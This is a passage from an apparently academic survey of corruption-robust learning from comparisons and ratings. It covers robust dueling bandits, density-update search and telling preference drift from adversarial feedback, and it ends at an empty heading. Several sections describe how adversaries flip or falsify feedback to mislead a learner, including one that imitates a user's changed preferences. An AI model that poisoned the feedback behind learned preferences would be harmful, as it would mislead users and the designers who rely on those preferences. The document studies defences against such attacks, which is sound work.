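Forgetting eventually removes a false answer, but it doesn't limit the damage while the answer is recent. As with the polyhedral questionnaire, a single false answer can defeat a method that trusts every answer completely. Suppose a learner is searching for a number between 0 and 1, such as the weight a user puts on brevity, and the user says only whether it is above or below each query. In an example from *Contextual Search in the Presence of Irrational Agents* (Krishnamurthy, Lykouris and colleagues, 2020), the true number is 3/4 and the first query is 1/2. If the user falsely answers "below", the learner discards everything above 1/2, including the true number. Even if all later answers are honest, the learner queries only numbers below 1/2, gets the answer "above" every time, and converges to 1/2.

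If there can be at most c lies, the learner can still find the correct answer to each query by repeating it up to 2c + 1 times and taking the majority answer. Finding the number to within ε then takes about (2c + 1) log₂(1/ε) queries. For an accuracy of 0.01, the learner needs 7 queries if all answers are honest and 147 if up to ten may be lies.

Repeating questions stops working when there are several weights to estimate. In each round of contextual search, the learner receives a feature vector u, picks a value y, and learns only whether ⟨u, θ⟩ is above or below y, where θ is the vector of unknown weights. For example, a shop sets a price for an item and sees whether the customer buys it. The learner doesn't choose u, so it may never be able to ask the same question twice.

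Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore wait for 2d(d + 1)c + 1 informative answers to different questions before discarding any weight vectors, where d is the number of features and c is the maximum number of lies. They then look for a plane such that every weight vector on one side contradicts at least c + 1 of those answers. The true θ contradicts at most c of them, so the learner can safely discard that side. With ten features and at most ten lies, each cut requires 2,201 answers, and finding the plane means considering every set of c answers that might be false.

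### Lowering a region's weight instead of deleting it

Paes Leme, Podimata and Schneider (2022), in *Corruption-Robust Contextual Search through Density Updates*, avoid the problem by never discarding anything. Their learner keeps a density f over all possible weight vectors, which starts out uniform. After each answer, it updates the density at every vector x:

- f(x) grows by half if x agrees with the answer and ⟨u, x⟩ is at least ε/2 from the query.
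- f(x) stays the same if ⟨u, x⟩ is within ε/2 of the query.
- f(x) falls by half if x disagrees with the answer and ⟨u, x⟩ is at least ε/2 from the query.

The learner picks its query so that equal amounts of the density lie on either side of this window. The gains and losses then cancel, so the density still adds up to 1.

In the one-dimensional example, with a very small ε, the two methods make these queries when the first answer is false and the rest are honest:

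| Query | Answer (truth 0.75) | Discarding half | Density update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below (false) | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | Above | 0.250 | 0.333 |
| 3 | Above | 0.375 | 0.444 |
| 4 | Above | 0.438 | 0.556 |
| 5 | Above | 0.469 | 0.704 |

After the lie, the upper half keeps a quarter of the density, and three honest answers bring the query back to within 0.05 of the truth.

To see how much harm C lies can do, consider the amount of density within ε/2 of the true θ. A lie can at most halve it. An honest answer never reduces it, and if the query was wrong by at least ε, the honest answer multiplies it by 3/2. The amount starts at about (ε/2)^d and can't exceed 1, so the number L of honest rounds with such an error satisfies

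(ε/2)^d (1/2)^C (3/2)^L ≤ 1.

Taking logarithms shows that L is of order C + d log(1/ε). With two features, ε = 0.1 and ten false comparisons, L is at most 31. If the ten rounds with false comparisons also count as errors, the learner makes at most 41 large errors, however long it runs. Each false comparison therefore causes about 1.7 further errors. The learner doesn't need to know C.

This bound is for the "ε-ball loss", which is 1 for a query that is wrong by at least ε and 0 for a closer one. The bound doesn't limit the total number of queries, and the learner never finds out which ones were close, so it can't tell when to stop. Classical bounds for Ulam's game, a guessing game in which some answers may be lies, are higher because they count every question.

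The method also takes a lot of computation. With d features, the density after T answers can have a different value in each of about T^d regions, or 10^24 for 1,000 answers and eight features. Paes Leme and colleagues give a second algorithm that queries the value at the density's centre of mass and tilts the density towards the side the answer indicates. Its running time is polynomial in both d and T. When the loss is the size of the error, its regret is of order C₁ + d log T, where C₁ is the total amount by which the adversary shifts the rewards behind the answers. Reversing an answer to a query that was only 0.01 from the truth adds slightly more than 0.01 to C₁.

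Both guarantees assume that honest answers are always correct. In the introductory example, the user sometimes honestly chooses the less accurate answer. Counting those choices as lies would use up about 380 units of budget in 1,000 comparisons, even with no adversary. A method for human comparisons therefore has to tolerate random errors separately from lies.

### Giving novel comparisons less weight

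Robust contextual dueling bandits (RCDB), the algorithm of Di and colleagues, does this by combining logistic regression with a limit on the influence of each comparison. In round t, the learner shows outcomes a_t and b_t, whose features differ by φ_t = φ(x_t,a_t) − φ(x_t,b_t). A strong adversary may flip up to C answers in total. The learner receives o_t, which is 1 if a_t appears to have won and 0 otherwise. Its estimate is the θ that solves

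λθ + Σ w_i (σ(φ_iᵀθ) − o_i) φ_i = 0,

where the sum covers all earlier comparisons. The bracket is the difference between the predicted probability and the recorded answer. If every weight w_i is 1, this is ordinary logistic regression with a small penalty λ on large values of θ.

The weights depend on how much the learner already knows about a comparison. The learner keeps the evidence matrix

V_t = λI + κ Σ w_i φ_i φ_iᵀ,

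where κ is a lower limit on the slope of σ. The novelty of a comparison is

n_t = √(φ_tᵀ V_t⁻¹ φ_t),

which is small if earlier comparisons have already covered the same differences in features. The weight is

w_t = min{1, α/n_t}.

With α = 0.1, a comparison with novelty 0.05 keeps its full weight of 1, while one with novelty 1 gets a weight of 0.1. A comparison's influence is its weight times its novelty, which is 0.05 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. This influence can never exceed α.

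In 2022, He et al. introduced this weight for ratings. It doesn't depend on the answer, so the method doesn't try to identify false answers. An adversary can't increase a false answer's weight by making it look plausible, but honest answers to novel questions also lose weight, which slows learning. For example, with one feature, λ = 1 and every φ_t = 1, the weighted method needs about 1.8 times as many comparisons as the unweighted one to reduce the novelty to 0.1.

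### How far C flips can move the estimate

Let θ̂ be the estimate and θ̂′ the estimate that the same comparisons would have produced without any flips. A flip changes o_i by exactly 1. Subtracting the equation for θ̂′ from the one for θ̂ gives

λ(θ̂ − θ̂′) + Σ w_i [σ(φ_iᵀθ̂) − σ(φ_iᵀθ̂′)] φ_i = a sum of terms ±w_i φ_i, one for each flip.

By the mean value theorem, each square bracket equals φ_iᵀ(θ̂ − θ̂′) times the slope of σ at some point between the two predictions. As long as those slopes are at least κ, the left-hand side is M(θ̂ − θ̂′) for a matrix M that is at least as large as V_t in every direction. It follows that

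√((θ̂ − θ̂′)ᵀ V_t (θ̂ − θ̂′)) ≤ √(zᵀ V_t⁻¹ z),

where z is the sum on the right-hand side of the previous equation.

A single flip contributes at most w_i √(φ_iᵀ V_t⁻¹ φ_i) to the last expression. Evidence only accumulates, so the square root is no larger now than it was in round i, when it equalled n_i. Each flip therefore contributes at most w_i n_i ≤ α, and C flips at most αC, even if their effects are all in the same direction.

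The distance on the left uses V_t, whereas novelty uses its inverse, so the estimate can move least in the directions with the most evidence. The flips can change the predicted difference in reward for a comparison with novelty n by at most nαC. With α = 0.1 and 20 flips, αC is 2. Suppose the honest prediction for a familiar comparison, with novelty 0.05, is 0.5. The flips can lower it to no lower than 0.4, which changes the win probability from 62% to 60%. If the novelty were 1, they could lower the same prediction to −1.5 and the win probability to 18%.

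Adding the other sources of error gives an uncertainty ellipsoid. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true θ is within distance β of the estimate in every round, where

β = √λ B + αC + √(d log((1 + 2T/λ)/δ)/κ)

and B is the largest length that θ may have. The √λ B term covers the penalty on large weights, αC covers the flips, and the last term covers random error. Unlike the set-membership ellipsoids, this one allows a small probability of failure but permits any pattern of C flips.

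Di and colleagues set α = √d/(C√κ), so αC equals √(d/κ) for any C. The ellipsoid then has about the same radius as it would without an adversary. This avoids the C√T term in the regret of earlier methods.

### Choosing which outcomes to compare

RCDB chooses the pair of outcomes a and b with the largest value of

(φ(x_t,a) + φ(x_t,b))ᵀθ̂_t + βn(a,b),

where n(a,b) is the novelty of comparing them. The first part is the sum of their estimated rewards, since both outcomes count towards regret. The second part is a bonus for pairs whose difference in reward is uncertain. This is called optimism, because it treats an uncertain pair as if it could turn out well.

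Suppose the estimated rewards of three answers are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2, and β is 2. Comparing the best two, with a novelty of 0.1, scores 1.9 + 0.2 = 2.1. Comparing the best with the worst, with a novelty of 0.3, scores 1.2 + 0.6 = 1.8. The learner can also show the best answer twice, which scores 2.0 because the novelty is zero. It therefore compares the best two. Once the novelty of that pair drops below 0.05, the learner shows the best answer twice and stops testing whether the second is better.

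If θ is inside the ellipsoid, this rule keeps the regret in each round below 2βn_t. Summed over all rounds with full weight, the regret is of order β√(dT/κ), ignoring logarithmic factors. Rounds with reduced weight add a term of order βd/(ακ). A smaller α limits the damage from flips, but it also makes the learner take longer to learn from novel comparisons, which adds regret. With Di and colleagues' choice of α, the total is of order

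(d√T + dC)/κ.

As long as C is no larger than about √T, flips don't increase the order of the regret. This allows about 100 flips in 10,000 comparisons, or 1%, but only about 1,000 in a million, or 0.1%. If a fixed share of the answers is false, both C and the regret bound grow in proportion to T.

For ratings, He and colleagues also considered the case where the best option is always better than every other by at least Δ. Ignoring logarithmic factors, regret is then of order d²/Δ + dC, so only the false ratings can make it grow with time.

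### What the slope κ costs

If feature vectors have length at most 1 and θ has length at most B, two rewards can differ by up to 2B. The logistic curve is flattest, and answers are least informative, at that difference, where the slope is

κ = 1/(2 + e^(2B) + e^(−2B)).

κ is about 0.105 for B = 1, 0.018 for B = 2 and 0.0025 for B = 3. With B = 2 and five features, dC/κ is about 283C. The regret in each round is at most 8, since both outcomes have rewards between −2 and 2. Even ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is therefore uninformative once more than about 3% of the answers are false.

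Di and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on the order of this bound for every possible link between rewards and choices. To prove the part that depends on C, they consider d items, one of which is better than the rest. The adversary uses its budget C to make comparisons involving the better item look like coin tosses. After dC/4 rounds, at least half of the items have appeared in fewer than C comparisons, and the learner has no evidence about which of them is best. With 20 items and a budget of 50, at least ten candidates remain after 250 rounds.

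The part of the proof that depends on κ uses a link that is a straight line with slope κ near zero. The logistic curve is much steeper near zero, and a good learner soon shows mostly pairs with similar rewards. A second version of the algorithm, RCDB-S, uses this by estimating the slope separately for each comparison. Its regret is of order

dB^(3/2)√T + dBC/κ + d²B²(1/κ² + B/κ).

For B = 2, the factor on √T falls from 57d to 2.8d. The factor 1/κ remains in the term for flips because a strong adversary can wait for pairs where the curve is flat. The last term doesn't grow with T, but with five features it is about 330,000. So, ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound becomes smaller than the original only after about 1.5 million rounds.

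### Four ways to attack

Di and colleagues tested RCDB on simulated users with five weights and 32 possible outcomes. The true θ had length 2, each run lasted 2,000 rounds, and the adversary could flip 45 answers, about 2% of the total. They averaged the results over ten runs for each of four attacks:

| Attack | What the adversary does |
|---|---|
| Greedy | Flips the first 45 answers |
| Random | Flips each answer with a fixed probability until the budget runs out |
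| Adversarial | Flips only answers that agree with the true preference |
| Misleading | Picks an inferior outcome and makes it win every comparison it appears in |

Under the greedy and random attacks, which ignore the pair shown and the true preference, RCDB had lower regret than three existing algorithms. The best of the three was CoLSTIM, which pairs the outcome that has the highest estimated reward with its toughest challenger.

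The "adversarial" attack was much more harmful to the existing algorithms. It flips only correct answers, so at the 62% win rate of the introductory example, each flip has about four times the effect of a random one. The misleading attack affected CoLSTIM most. RCDB performed well under both attacks.

One of the competitors, MaxPairUCB, chooses pairs by the same rule as RCDB but doesn't use the weights, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the weights. Di and colleagues tuned the existing algorithms separately for each attack, whereas RCDB used settings based only on C. When they varied the number of flips in the greedy attack from 20 to 200, RCDB's regret rose roughly linearly, as the bound predicts.

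The formula gives a much larger ellipsoid than these results suggest is necessary. With the experiment's settings and 95% confidence, β is about 78, mostly because of random error and the small value of κ. After 2,000 rounds, the ellipsoid would extend at least 14 from its centre along its longest axis, although the true θ has length 2. Even if the comparisons covered all directions evenly, it would take more than 100,000 rounds to reduce this distance to 2. The simulations are therefore better evidence than the theorem that the weights help over a few thousand comparisons. However, they used only four attacks, none of which was designed to exploit RCDB's weights.

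### When nobody knows how many answers are false

RCDB needs the attacker's budget C to set α, but in practice the learner won't know it. He et al. proved that no algorithm can fully overcome this problem when the adversary is strong. If an algorithm's regret with honest feedback is at most R, some adversary with a budget of order R/d can make the algorithm's regret grow in proportion to T.

For example, suppose an assistant learns from ratings to choose between an accurate answer worth 1 and a brief answer worth 0.5. If its regret is at most 200 over 10,000 rounds, it shows the brief answer at most 400 times. Now suppose the brief answer is really worth 1.5, but an adversary lowers its rating by 1 whenever the assistant shows it. The ratings look the same as before, so the assistant still shows the brief answer at most 400 times. The adversary changes the ratings by at most 400 in total,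 while the assistant loses 0.5 in each of at least 9,600 rounds, or at least 4,800 in total. The more efficiently the assistant avoids an option that seems bad, the less the adversary has to change the ratings to hide that the option is good. With many options, the adversary can hide one that the assistant rarely tries, which requires even less change.

A weak adversary would need more false ratings to use this trick. To be sure of hiding the brief answer's value, it would have to falsify that answer's rating in all 10,000 rounds. Di and colleagues note that a general method called COBE can turn algorithms that require the value of C into ones that don't, but only against weak adversaries.

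The density method for contextual search also works without knowing C, even though its regret is very low when answers are honest. In contextual search, an honest answer to a query far from the truth exposes the error, so the adversary has to keep lying to hide it. A bandit learner gets no such correction for options it doesn't show.

He et al., and later Di et al., replace the unknown C with a tolerance threshold C̄ that the designer chooses. For comparisons, α becomes √d/(C̄√κ). If the true number of flips is at most C̄, regret is of order (d√T + dC̄)/κ. If it is larger, the only guarantee is the trivial one that regret grows no faster than T.

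Setting C̄ = √T therefore does not change the order of the regret, and it protects against 100 flips in 10,000 comparisons. A higher threshold protects against more flips but raises the bound even if every answer is honest. Raising C̄ from 100 to 1,000 makes the bound 5.5 times as large, ignoring constants and logarithms. He et al. proved that, for ratings, this trade-off is the best possible up to logarithmic factors. Designers therefore have to decide how much performance with honest users to give up for protection against attackers.

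The threshold is easier to choose if false answers come from inexperience rather than an attack. Suppose people make fewer mistakes as they get used to the task, and the chance of a false answer in round t is 1/√t. The expected total is about 2√T, or 200 in 10,000 comparisons, so a threshold of order √T is enough. If the chance falls only as t^(−1/4), the total is about 1,300 and the regret bound grows as T^(3/4). Most of these mistakes also happen early, when comparisons are novel and RCDB gives them little weight. These totals exclude the random error that the Bradley–Terry model already allows for.

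### Batches of clicks and late answers

Some feedback is more precise than a single click or comparison. For example, a click rate averaged over 100 users has a hundredth of the variance of a single click, so ordinary statistical weighting would count it 100 times as much. This makes the average a valuable target for an attacker. Kim, Lee and Yun (2026), in *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits*, point out that a platform may know exactly how many users a rate covers without knowing whether their clicks were genuine.

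The algorithm gives each observation its ordinary statistical weight or α divided by its novelty, whichever is smaller. With α = 0.1 and a novelty of 0.05, the limit is 2, so a single click keeps its weight of 1, while the average of 100 clicks gets a weight of 2. A precise observation therefore gets its full weight only when the learner already has a lot of similar evidence.

If C is known and κ again stands for the smallest slope, the regret is of order

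d√(Σ g_t s_t) + d²g_max/κ + dC/κ,

where the last term applies if C is at least 1. Here g_t is 1 for a single click and 1/n for an average of n clicks, g_max is the largest of these values, and s_t is the slope of the curve at the best option. If each observation is one click and users accept the best option 99% of the time, s_t is about 0.01 and the first term is only a tenth of d√T. Kim and colleagues also proved lower bounds that match the first term up to logarithmic factors, but there is still a gap of 1/κ in the term for corruption. The algorithm updates its estimate once per round and stores about d² numbers, whereas RCDB refits θ to all past comparisons. It covers feedback on one option at a time rather than choices between two.

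Comparisons may also arrive late, for example when users judge a recommendation only after trying it. While answers are outstanding, the learner has less evidence, so each answer it does have can move the estimate further. In Oh (2026), in *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays*, the learner uses similar weights to limit the combined effect of delays and flips. The regret is of order

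d(√T + C + D),

omitting factors that depend on κ. D is the mean delay if delays are random, or the square root of the total delay if an adversary chooses them. Suppose 10,000 comparisons arrive 100 rounds late on average. D is 100 if the delays are random, which is no larger than √T, but 1,000 if an adversary chose them.

The same algorithm works for each kind of delay, but setting α as the theory requires takes upper bounds on the total corruption and delay. Oh's setting also allows features that become known only after the choice, such as the temperature of a delivered meal, which the learner predicts from features available beforehand. When there are no such features and an adversary chooses the delays, lower bounds show that the regret is within a factor of about √d of the best possible.

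### The assumptions of fixed preferences and known features

These guarantees assume that θ never changes. RCDB has no forgetting factor, so after a change it keeps relying on old comparisons. Treating the change as corruption helps only briefly. In the introductory example, swapping the user's weights has the same effect on the results as flipping about 245 of every 1,000 comparisons, so it would reach a tolerance threshold of 100 after about 400 comparisons. RCDB can tolerate a brief lapse or a small shift in taste, but lasting drift requires a method that also gives old comparisons less weight.

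The guarantees also assume that the reward is a linear function of features the system knows. He and colleagues' method can tolerate small departures from this assumption. If a linear model's ratings are never off by more than 0.01, the method can treat the errors over 10,000 rounds as a corruption budget of 100, which is about √T. But this budget grows in proportion to T, which is faster than √T, so a persistent error eventually dominates. Failing to record an important feature, such as whether an answer is polite, could produce much larger errors, and weighting comparisons by novelty can't reveal that the feature is missing.

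The theorem can apply to features from a neural network if the network stays fixed and only the final weights change. If the network also learns from the comparisons, false answers can alter the features and therefore how the system measures a comparison's novelty. A false answer's influence is then no longer guaranteed to stay below α. Di and colleagues leave robust learning with neural networks as an open problem.

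## Telling changed preferences from attacks

Even a method that forgets old answers and limits the influence of new ones can't always be right, because a user whose preferences have changed and an adversary can give exactly the same answers.

### Two histories with the same answers

Suppose an assistant has learned that a user's weights on accuracy and brevity are (1.0, 0.5). One of two things then happens over the next m comparisons:

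- The weights change to (0.5, 1.0), and the user answers honestly.
- The weights stay the same, and a strong adversary flips some of the answers.

In the second history, the adversary flips a random 39% of the accurate answer's wins, or about 24 flips per 100 comparisons. This lowers the answer's apparent win rate from 62% to 38%, exactly as if the user's preferences had changed.

The assistant receives answers with the same distribution in both histories, so it behaves the same way in both. It loses 0.5 in reward for each accurate answer it shows if the weights have changed, and for each brief one if they haven't. If we average the loss over the two answers in each pair, the expected losses in the two histories add up to 0.5m, so at least one of them is 0.25m or more.

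The same reasoning works for any reward difference u that changes sign. The adversary must flip a share σ(u) − σ(−u) of the comparisons, which is never more than u/2. A budget of C flips therefore lasts at least 2C/u comparisons on average, and the learner loses at least u/2 per comparison in one of the histories. Multiplying the two gives a loss of at least C, or one unit of reward per flip, regardless of the size of u.

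Collecting more answers of the same kind doesn't help distinguish the two histories. Each sequence of answers is equally probable under both, so by Bayes' rule the answers don't change the odds between them. Designers who think that real changes are ten times as common as attacks should still think so after 1,000 comparisons. Acting on those odds lowers the average loss but not the worst-case loss.

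However, the adversary must keep flipping answers to imitate a lasting change in preferences. Feng and Rezaeimoghadam (2026) point out in *Optimal Contextual Pricing in Non-Stationary Environments* that a lasting shift counts only once towards the path length, although it may contradict many later answers. The swap of weights adds 0.71 to the path length whether it lasts for 100 comparisons or 10,000. Imitating it takes about 24 flips over 100 comparisons and 2,450 over 10,000.

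Theorists use similar imitations to prove lower bounds for fixed preferences. *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (Castiglioni and Stradi, 2026) considers a seller who learns only whether each customer buys. The item is worth 1, but an adversary makes the early answers look as if it were worth 1/2. Only prices above 1/2 can expose the trick, and if the item really is worth 1/2, each such price loses a sale. The paper proves that a seller who doesn't know C can't guarantee, with probability 1 − 1/T, a regret of order C plus a term that grows more slowly than log² T. This extra regret is modest because a seller facing a fixed value can test less and less often, whereas a seller whose item may change in value at any time has to keep testing.

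An adversary can imitate different preferences by corrupting fewer answers when the answers that would reveal the imitation are rare. In a lower bound by Kim and colleagues, the adversary only needs to replace rewards of 1, which occur with a small probability p, so a corruption budget of C lasts for a number of rounds proportional to C/p.

### What a short memory costs under attack

Score each comparison 1 if the accurate answer wins and −1 if it loses. A discounted average with γ = 0.99 gives the last k answers a combined weight of 1 − γ^k, and each flip changes a score by 2. Ten consecutive flips can therefore move the average by up to

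2(1 − 0.99^10) ≈ 0.19.

In a plain average of 10,000 answers, they move it by 0.002.

Honest answers in the example average about 0.24, so ten flips nearly erase the user's preference for accuracy. If the adversary flips every win for the accurate answer, the discounted average reaches zero after about 22 comparisons and 14 flips. Starting from 10,000 honest answers, the plain average would reach zero only after about 2,450 comparisons and 1,520 flips. Choosing the memory length that is best for honest answers ignores this difference.

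A flip's effect on the discounted average, summed over all later rounds, is 2 for any γ, because the weights add up to 1. A shorter memory concentrates that effect in fewer rounds. The assistant's choice of answer changes only when the average crosses zero, and a burst of flips can push a short-memory average across zero when it would barely move a long-memory one.

A long memory protects much less against a sustained attack. Flipping 12 of every 100 answers is enough to reduce the average score of new comparisons to zero. Any discounted average then converges to zero too, and a larger γ only delays this.

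### What a contradiction proves

Many algorithms restart when new answers contradict old ones. What the contradiction proves depends on which kind of trouble the designers have ruled out.

*Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2026) assumes fixed preferences. The learner watches an agent's choices and records the preferences they imply as arrows in a graph. Honest choices never produce a cycle, such as A above B, B above C and C above A, so a cycle means that at least one choice since the last restart was false. The algorithm restarts when it finds a cycle, and therefore restarts at most once per false choice. The cycle may appear several rounds after the false choice. In one example, the agent's choice is corrupted in round 2 and the cycle appears in round 4.

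Feng and Rezaeimoghadam assume the opposite. Their seller posts a price in each round and learns whether the customer buys. The answers are always truthful, but θ drifts by a total of at most V, which the seller knows. In the simplest case, where all customers have the same features, the algorithm works in batches of at most √(T/V) rounds. Each batch has the following steps:

1. A binary search narrows the customer's value to an interval of width δ = √(V/T).
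2. The seller charges δ less than the lower end of the interval.
3. If a customer rejects that price, the value must have moved by at least δ during the batch, so the seller starts a new batch immediately.

Rejections can end at most V/δ batches. A rise in value never causes a rejection, so each batch also has a time limit. The regret is of order √(TV) log T, and no deterministic algorithm can do better than √(TV), apart from logarithmic factors.

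False answers would break this method, because a single one can send its binary search to the wrong range, as in the previous section. Let T = 10,000 and V = 1, so a batch lasts 100 rounds and δ is 0.01. If the customer's value is 0.75 and an adversary falsifies the first answer of a batch, the search ends just below 0.5, and the seller charges 0.48 for the remaining 93 rounds. The customer accepts every time, so no contradiction occurs, and the seller loses about 25 in revenue. An adversary who does this in all 100 batches removes about a third of the possible revenue by falsifying 1% of the answers.

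Contradictions can also mislead an algorithm about the speed of drift. *Learning to Price Against a Moving Target* (Paes Leme, Sivan and colleagues, 2021) describes an algorithm for sellers who don't know how fast a customer's valuation changes. It starts with a very low guess of that speed and doubles the guess whenever truthful answers contradict it. An adversary could trigger the same doubling with false answers, making a stable customer seem to change quickly. The seller would then trust old answers less, which makes further attacks easier.

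When θ is fixed, redundancy is a good defence. Castiglioni and Stradi consider a simplified version of their problem in which the seller also learns whether each price was close to the true value. They keep 2C + 1 separate sets of evidence, at most C of which can contain a false answer. Each set gives a lower limit on the value, and the seller charges the (C + 1)-th largest of these limits. C bad sets can't push this price above the true value or far below it. But a real change in θ can make every set outdated at once, and their agreement then shows only what was true before the change.

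With several features, even small honest changes can look like large errors. Feng and Rezaeimoghadam construct an example in which, for instance with δ = 0.01, θ never moves by more than 0.03. Two questions about nearly the same combination of features leave a region where the first weight is at most 0.01, although its true value is 0.5. Their algorithm therefore keeps several regions, each tolerating twice as much drift as the one before. It keeps exploring until every nonempty region is narrow enough for its tolerance. The extra regions protect against drift in θ, but a flipped answer can still be wrong by more than any of the smaller tolerances.

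### Guarantees when rewards move and feedback is false

Di and Gu allow both problems at once. In their October 2026 paper, an adversary may choose a new θ_t in every round, and a strong adversary may also falsify the ratings by a total of C. With K options and d features, their algorithm has regret of order

√(dT log K) + dC,

ignoring other logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound had √(d³T) as its first term. With 5 features, 32 options and 10,000 rounds, that term falls from about 1,120 to 420.

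The algorithm gives each option a radius that limits how far one unit of falsification can move the option's estimated reward, whichever option the learner showed. The radius never shrinks. The algorithm then adds a bonus to each option's estimated total, large enough to cancel any reduction from C units of falsification. An adversary therefore can't hide a good option with a little falsification on the rare occasions when the learner tries it. The method has to know C. It also works for a continuous range of options, but only by checking a number of them that grows exponentially with d. Di and Gu leave open whether an efficient algorithm can match the bound.

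Falsification can't be treated as extra movement of θ, because there may be no single θ that fits the false ratings. Suppose the assistant has a third answer that is both accurate and brief, with features (1, 1). With weights (1.0, 0.5), the three answers are worth 1, 0.5 and 1.5. The adversary lowers the third answer's rating to 0.5 whenever the assistant shows it. No weight vector fits the ratings 1, 0.5 and 0.5, because the third would have to be the sum of the other two. An adversary who wants to pass for a changed user can avoid this inconsistency by choosing false ratings that all fit one new θ.

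Di and Gu's guarantee is consistent with the argument from two histories, because it measures regret against the best single option for the whole period. If the user's weights change for less than half of that period, always showing the accurate answer has no regret in either history. If the change lasts longer, imitating it requires falsifying more than 12% of the answers, so the term dC grows in proportion to T. The theorem therefore protects against falsification while θ moves, but it doesn't require the learner to track θ.

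Other results count drift itself as corruption. *Best-of-Three-Worlds Linear Bandit Algorithm with Variance-Adaptive Regret Bounds* (2023) defines C as the total distance of the loss vectors from one fixed vector. By that measure, a user who swaps the two weights adds 0.71 to C in every later round.

The conflict also appears when many machines learn together. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning* (2023) studies the case where some participants send malicious updates to a shared model. It shows that when the losses may change arbitrarily, gradient methods can guarantee only regret proportional to the number of rounds T, even with state-of-the-art rules for combining updates that limit the influence of outliers. Regret can grow more slowly if the losses are random instead.

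A simple way to get some protection from both drift and falsification is to restart a corruption-robust learner on a schedule. Suppose the learner is He and colleagues' method for ratings, restarted every Δ rounds with a tolerance threshold of √Δ. If θ travels a distance P within a block, each rating is off by at most P (for features of length at most 1), so drift uses up at most ΔP of the tolerance. A block has regret of order √Δ if falsification and drift together stay within √Δ, and otherwise it may lose something in every round. At most (C + ΔP_T)/√Δ blocks can go wrong. Ignoring d and logarithmic factors, the total regret is therefore of order

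T/√Δ + C√Δ + P_TΔ^(3/2).

For T = 10,000, C = 100 and Δ = 100, the first two terms are 1,000 each. If the weights swap gradually, the third adds about 700. For a user who never changes, the same learner without restarts has a bound of order √T + C, or 200. Restarting makes attacks easier because slightly more than 10 units of falsification can spoil a block, whereas a learner without restarts and with a threshold of 100 can withstand 100 units. A better algorithm might reduce this loss, but the argument from two histories shows that some loss proportional to C is unavoidable.

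### Waiting before accepting a change

Waiting can expose an adversary who can't keep up the imitation. *Offline Change Detection under Contamination* (2022) assumes that at most a fixed share η of the data in any sufficiently long stretch is false. In the example, an attack can then lower an unchanged user's win rate for accuracy from 62% to no less than 62% − η, and raise a changed user's from 38% to no more than 38% + η. These ranges don't overlap if η is below about 12.2%, so the assistant can decide by whether the accurate answer wins more than half of the comparisons. To be right 95% of the time, it needs roughly this many:

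| Largest share of false answers | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 43 |
| 5% | 130 |
| 10% | 1,340 |
| Above 12.2% | No number is enough |

If the limit is instead a total of 100 flips, the share of comparisons that can be flipped falls below 12.2% after about 820 comparisons, and random error makes the wait somewhat longer. During that wait, a user whose tastes have really changed keeps getting the wrong kind of answer.

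*Adversarially robust change point detection* (2021) allows contamination of up to half of the data. The limit is much lower in this example because honest answers are already close to evenly split. Even within the limit, an attack can fake a change or hide a real one. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) describes the same dangers for systems that monitor data streams. False data can set off an alarm in a stable period, and during a real change it can slow, exaggerate or stop the system's adaptation. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) constructs streams whose drift commonly used detectors miss.

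Delay has a different benefit when the problem is temporary correlation. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (Buyukkalayci, Hanna and Fragouli, 2026) studies options whose availability depends on what was available recently. Its learner waits a set number of rounds before using each reward, and the bias from the correlation shrinks exponentially with the length of the delay. If the correlation falls by 10% per round, 44 rounds reduce it to about 1% of its original size. But the proof requires that the available options evolve independently of what the learner does, whereas an attacker can watch the learner and keep attacking for as long as the delay lasts.

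### Trusted answers

The assistant could tell a changed preference from an attack by getting some answers that the adversary can't alter, for example by asking the user in person. If those answers are honest and the only two possibilities are the old weights and the swapped ones, about 43 trusted comparisons are enough to identify the right weights 95% of the time. However, if only one in every 100 comparisons is trusted, collecting that many would take about 4,300 comparisons.

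Rangi, Xu and Tran-Thanh (2021), in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, study a learner that can verify some rewards, seeing them without contamination, when rewards don't drift. An expected number of verifications of order log T lets the learner recover fully from any attack, even by a strong adversary. If the learner is limited to B verifications, a second algorithm has regret of order C or T/√B, whichever is smaller, ignoring logarithmic factors, but this guarantee covers only weak adversaries. With 10,000 rounds and 100 verifications, T/√B is 1,000, so verification improves the bound only when C is larger than that.

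Drift requires more verification because old verified answers go out of date. If the total number of verifications grows only logarithmically, the learner verifies less and less often and may have no recent trusted answer when the user's preferences change. Trusted answers also have to reflect that user's preferences. Replacing the user's answers with those of vetted staff keeps attackers out, but it doesn't show whether the user's tastes have changed.

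### Several sources with different errors

A false change may also stand out if it appears in only one of several sources. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, study M sources, such as human raters and reward models, that all judge the same pairs. Each source's probability of preferring an outcome may differ from the ideal one, but these differences add up to at most ω over K rounds. Their algorithm has regret of order

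√(K/M) + ω,

and no algorithm can improve on this order, ignoring logarithmic factors. Simply pooling the answers as if they were all unbiased can produce regret of order ω√K. With K = 10,000 and ω = 50, going from 4 sources to 100 reduces the first term from 50 to 10 but leaves the second at 50. Pooling could cost about 5,000.

More sources reduce random error, but they don't reduce ω, because every source may be wrong in the same direction. The budget is also strict, since a source that is always off by 5 percentage points uses up 500 of it over 10,000 rounds. The theory also assumes one fixed reward and sources with independent random errors, so it doesn't by itself provide a way to distinguish drift from an attack.

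Separate sources of feedback can help distinguish changed preferences from attacks if the attacker controls only some of them and they all measure the preferences being learned. A company that wants to know what its customers generally prefer could compare answers from its website with those from telephone interviews. A shift that appears only on the website would be suspicious, unless the two groups of customers really differ. Other people's answers are much less useful for checking a shift in a single user's preferences, since one person can change when nobody else does.

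### Response times

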